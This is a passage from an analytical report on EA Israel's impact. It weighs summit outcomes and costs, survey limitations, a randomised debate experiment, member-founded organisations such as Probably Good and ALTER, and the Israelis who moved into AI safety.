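- A researcher in women's health started to investigate whether her subject should be a priority for effective altruists.

None of these people moved into AI safety. The lawyer is perhaps the strongest evidence that the summit made a difference, because someone who had never heard of biosecurity was unlikely to start working on it that year otherwise. The organisation the lawyer is helping appears to be ALTER, though EA Israel gives its name slightly differently. Even in this case the result is uncertain, since ALTER wrote in mid-2026 that the war had paused much of its discussion with officials about updating Israel's rules on biological risks.

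The engineer's case is harder to judge because EA Israel doesn't explain whether the engineer was already considering the degree, or why sustainable development is a better use of those skills than the previous job. Gidon Kadosh, EA Israel's first chief executive, commented that the summit had led him to change some of his career plans. He is not a typical attendee, but his comment shows that such events can influence experienced members as well as newcomers.

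The summit also had institutional results. The news site Mako covered it, and the Israel Innovation Authority then got in touch and gave a keynote address. In 2026, a partner organisation was still applying for money to direct semiconductor and quantum engineers towards problems that effective altruists prioritise, which could eventually help AI safety.

### What the summit cost

EA Israel puts the cost at about $34 per attendee. It spent $12,200 and recovered some of this from tickets and sponsors, for a net cost of $7,800. With 220 attendees, that is slightly over $35 each.

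The $7,800 leaves out the main cost, staff time. The summit took about one full-time post for four months. EA Israel's annual budget of $220,000 pays for 2.3 posts, or about $95,700 each, so four months of one post cost about $31,900. Adding the $7,800 brings the total to about $39,700, or about $180 per attendee and $360 per newcomer.

This rough estimate may overstate the staff cost, because the annual budget covers more than salaries, but it also leaves out the volunteers' time. If the lawyer and the engineer were the only two important results, and both were entirely due to the summit, each cost about $20,000. That could be good value if either does decades of valuable work, but poor value if both would have changed direction anyway.

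The summit also shows that a donor can fund an event without causing it. A funder refused EA Israel a grant, and the group held the summit anyway. It now wants $20,000 for a second one. If that one would also go ahead without a grant, the donor would be paying only for improvements. About half of the money is for catering, because the food ran out at lunch in 2026, and about a quarter is for an event manager. The manager may be the better purchase, because one could reduce the four months of staff work and give EA Israel more time for its career programmes.

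### The 2021 community survey

EA Israel's earlier survey, *EA Israel Community Survey 2021* (Kabakovitch, Raveh and Avner, 2021), covered people's involvement over a longer period. It drew on 73 answers to a general questionnaire and 13 to a longer one for core members. A third of respondents had significantly adjusted their career choices because of effective altruism. Of those with a significant income, 62% gave regularly to effective charities, though most gave only a small share of what they earned.

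If the "third" refers to the 73 general respondents, about 24 people had made a significant change. EA Israel had between 1,300 and 2,100 followers at the time, so if no other followers had made such a change, the share was between 1% and 2%. Kabakovitch and colleagues warned that the respondents had selected themselves and probably didn't represent the wider group. To encourage responses, a member had promised to donate 10 shekels per response to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell. This incentive appealed most to people who already cared about effective giving.

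The career question was about the influence of effective altruism in general. Half of the respondents had first come across the movement outside EA Israel, so a book or a foreign organisation may have prompted some of the changes. Most of the core members said that EA Israel had been important to their positive impact, but only 13 people answered that questionnaire, and they were among the group's most committed volunteers.

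The survey provides almost no information about AI safety. The team omitted a question about preferred causes from the general questionnaire to keep it short. It asked core members the question but did not publish their answers because it thought they would be of little use without the wider community's. There is therefore also no baseline for checking whether interest in AI has grown since.

A single survey can't show how long a change lasts, either. Guy Raveh, who co-wrote it, later gave up on the movement. To find out how common that is, EA Israel would have to survey the same people again.

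### An experiment with debaters

EA Israel was also involved in a stronger kind of study. In October 2020, it helped run the online Effective Altruism Debating Championship with the World Universities Debating Championship. According to EA Israel, more than 150 people from 25 countries took part and watched over ten hours of material on effective altruism to prepare. The German debating site Achte Minute reported in *Team “Social Contract” wins Effective Altruism Debating Championship* (2020) that the finalists debated whether people who have met their own basic needs have a moral duty to give their wealth to reduce poverty.

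EA Israel used the tournament and an accompanying lecture series to run a randomised experiment on ways of promoting effective altruism. Randomisation addresses the counterfactual problem directly because groups chosen by lot should be alike on average beforehand, so the group that doesn't receive the material being tested shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without it. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Debate Championship* (2021) lists three grants totalling $5,915, part of which was for research on how well participants understood the movement's ideas.

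In 2021 EA Israel was still analysing the results, and it does not seem to have published them since. It has not publicly explained how it divided the participants or what each group received. The organisers had asked whether people's views had changed and whether they were willing to donate or to share what they had learned. They said they would report any interesting conclusions, but a finding of no effect could go unreported because it may seem uninteresting, even though it would be very useful to other groups.

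The experiment might not have given a clear answer in any case. If the organisers had split 150 debaters into two equal groups, and about 20% of the comparison group had later joined a local effective altruism group, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Career changes, the outcome that matters most for AI safety, would have been much rarer and taken years to appear. The organisers collected contact details for later surveys, but at the time they knew of only a couple of participants who had become active in related Facebook groups.

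EA Israel also reported that the championship led to over $4,000 in donations. At least some of this was Open Philanthropy's money, which the winning team gave to the Against Malaria Foundation. The winners chose the charity, but Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the money on something worthwhile anyway, so the championship added less than the full amount donated.

Researchers outside Israel have run a randomised test of a related question, whether information about effective altruism changes which organisations people choose to support. Berge, Berge and colleagues report in *Impacts of effective altruism on donor behaviour* that the information did not reduce support for groups that campaign for political change, which some critics had feared it would. It increased support for organisations that work internationally, mainly among people who were less inclined to treat everyone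 alike and trusted charities less.

This result is encouraging in a country where many people prefer to help fellow citizens. But choosing a different charity is much easier than leaving a job, so the study provides little evidence about recruiting researchers.

### Organisations that members founded

A community can also have an effect through the organisations its members start. By 2023 EA Israel was focusing more on helping members launch projects, though the most successful example, Probably Good, had started several years earlier.

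Sella and Omer Nevo founded Probably Good after several years of giving career advice in Israel. In announcing it, they described themselves as brothers and Omer as another co-founder of EA Israel. He is almost certainly the Omer Nevo who later helped start the testing company Irregular, so he is much more closely connected to the community than his recent biographies suggest.

80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known career adviser, concentrates on a few priority problems. The brothers wanted to help people it did not serve well, so Probably Good set out to advise people with a wider range of values and interests. Probably Good says it has helped more than 85 people into careers it considers impactful since late 2024. That is about 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period, which implies an earlier total of only about five.

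It is hard to tell how much of this is due to EA Israel. Sella Nevo thought Probably Good would probably not exist without the group. But 80,000 Hours had publicly described the gaps it hoped others would fill, so someone else might have started something similar. In that case, EA Israel made it happen sooner or better. The growth also followed a large foreign grant and a change of leadership, neither of which had much to do with the Israeli community.

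Probably Good also has to decide how much credit it deserves for each of the 85 changes. In a discussion of its *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next* (2026), it said it asks people how likely they would have been to make the change without its help, and looks at their written comments and which services they used. It called this "very much a work in progress". The total includes people working on many causes, so it can't be used as a count of people who entered AI safety.

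Heron is more relevant to AI and has a clearer link to EA Israel, but does not yet have a comparable record of careers. ALTER and MentaLeap also had help from the group or drew on its members, but David Manheim and Itay Yona already had relevant expertise and might well have started them anyway.

### A 40% chance, according to language models

ALTER's main work is on policy, where effects are even harder to trace. Its 2025 paper, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argued for a body that would develop and update standards for auditing AI systems. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, later proposed a new institution, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to publicise the idea. In mid-2026, ALTER wrote that language models "estimated a 40% probability" that its paper had substantially informed the proposal, directly or indirectly.

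A language model can compare the two texts and find similar arguments, but it has no access to what Hassabis read, whom he talked to or what his staff wrote in earlier drafts. Similar proposals can also have a common source. Financial auditing has had standards boards for decades, and anyone thinking about AI audits might borrow the idea.

ALTER did not publish the question it asked, the names of the models or the range of their answers. The wording matters because models often give the answer that a question's wording suggests. "Directly or indirectly" is also a broad test, since a paper could meet it by influencing one person who later spoke to another.

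ALTER could check whether such estimates mean anything by removing the authors' names from its paper and asking the models the same question about ten similar papers, including some that came out after the proposal. If the models also gave the later papers about a 40% chance, their answers would reflect similarity of subject rather than evidence of influence.

Even if the 40% estimate were right, the paper would probably have had no substantial influence. The proposal would also have to differ from what Hassabis would otherwise have written, someone would have to adopt it, and the new institution would have to make AI safer. If each of these three steps had a one-in-five chance, the overall chance that the paper made AI safer would be about 0.3%, not 40%. That might still justify an inexpensive paper, because the stakes are high.

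A citation, an acknowledgement or an account from someone who worked on the proposal would be much better evidence. It also helps to wait for the final result. ALTER refers to the "nominal success" of its campaign to add iodine to Israeli salt, but in mid-2026 the government had still not published the regulations for public comment.

### Who has moved into AI safety?

At least nine people with some public connection to the Israeli groups have moved into AI safety or closely related security work, or begun research in the field. The table leaves out people such as Vanessa Kosoy, who was working on alignment before EA Israel existed, and people who mainly run programmes for others.

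| Person | Move | Known part played by the Israeli groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shay Ben Moshe | From healthcare research to alignment, about 2023 | Friends in EA Israel encouraged his search for a more useful career |
| Ram Rachum | Research on cooperation and deception between AI agents, by 2023 | ALTER met him through its conference and funded a fellowship |
| Bary Levy | Into AI safety, from about 2022 | He had already decided to move; MentaLeap helped him learn and find opportunities |
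| Sella Nevo | From flood forecasting to AI security policy | He co-founded EA Israel |
| Omer Nevo | From Google to testing AI models, 2023 | He co-founded EA Israel |
| Dan Lahav | From IBM to testing AI models, 2023 | None known in the move; he teaches an online course with Sella Nevo |
| Asher Brass | From medical-device security to AI policy | None known in the move; he later became a fellow at ALTER |
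| Aharon Azulay | From image-generation software to technical AI safety, 2024 | None known |
| Amit LeVi | Began alignment research as a student, from 2023 | None known in the move; ALTER's prize later recognised his work |

Only Ben Moshe, Rachum and Levy clearly had help from an Israeli group as they entered the field. Rachum's case is the best documented, because ALTER both found and paid him. The arguments might have convinced Ben Moshe without EA Israel, though perhaps later.

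The Nevo brothers are harder to classify because they were already interested in doing good when they started the group. Depending on how strictly one counts, EA Israel could be credited with part of both careers or with neither.

Nine is certainly an undercount of the people who have moved. Many people never describe their careers in public, and someone who took a course in 2022 may have joined a safety team abroad without telling the organisers. But a large number of unreported moves seems unlikely, because groups have good reason to mention their successes when they apply for money.

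### How programmes abroad measure their results

Larger organisations also find it hard to measure what they achieve. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported that the number of people engaging with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, compared with a target of 7.5–10%. It had 66 core staff by the end of that year, nearly 30 times as many as EA Israel, but wrote that it needed better evaluation to judge its overall cost-effectiveness.

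The Centre for Effective Altruism treats growth at the early stages of involvement as potential impact, and growth at the later stages as a better sign of impact that people have already had. By that standard, most of the Impact Summit's results are still potential. The Centre's conferences produced an estimated $2.6 million in pledges to charity in 2025, but it acknowledged that it had not yet worked out how much of this would have been pledged without them.

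High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers change careers, had only 1.6 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, fewer than EA Israel has now. In its report on that year, it removed a few career changes it had counted earlier but which never happened. EA Israel could do the same without hiring anyone, by contacting the people on its summit list after a year and publishing the corrected results.

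Advising in another field gives some idea of how many career changes to expect. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, knew of only eight from a year of advising, according to a staff member's comment on *Why you should apply for career advising*. The same comment described the advising as one of the organisation's most successful programmes. Animal Advocacy Careers had also started its own randomised trial by about 2021, so a small nonprofit with more applicants than places could run such a study.
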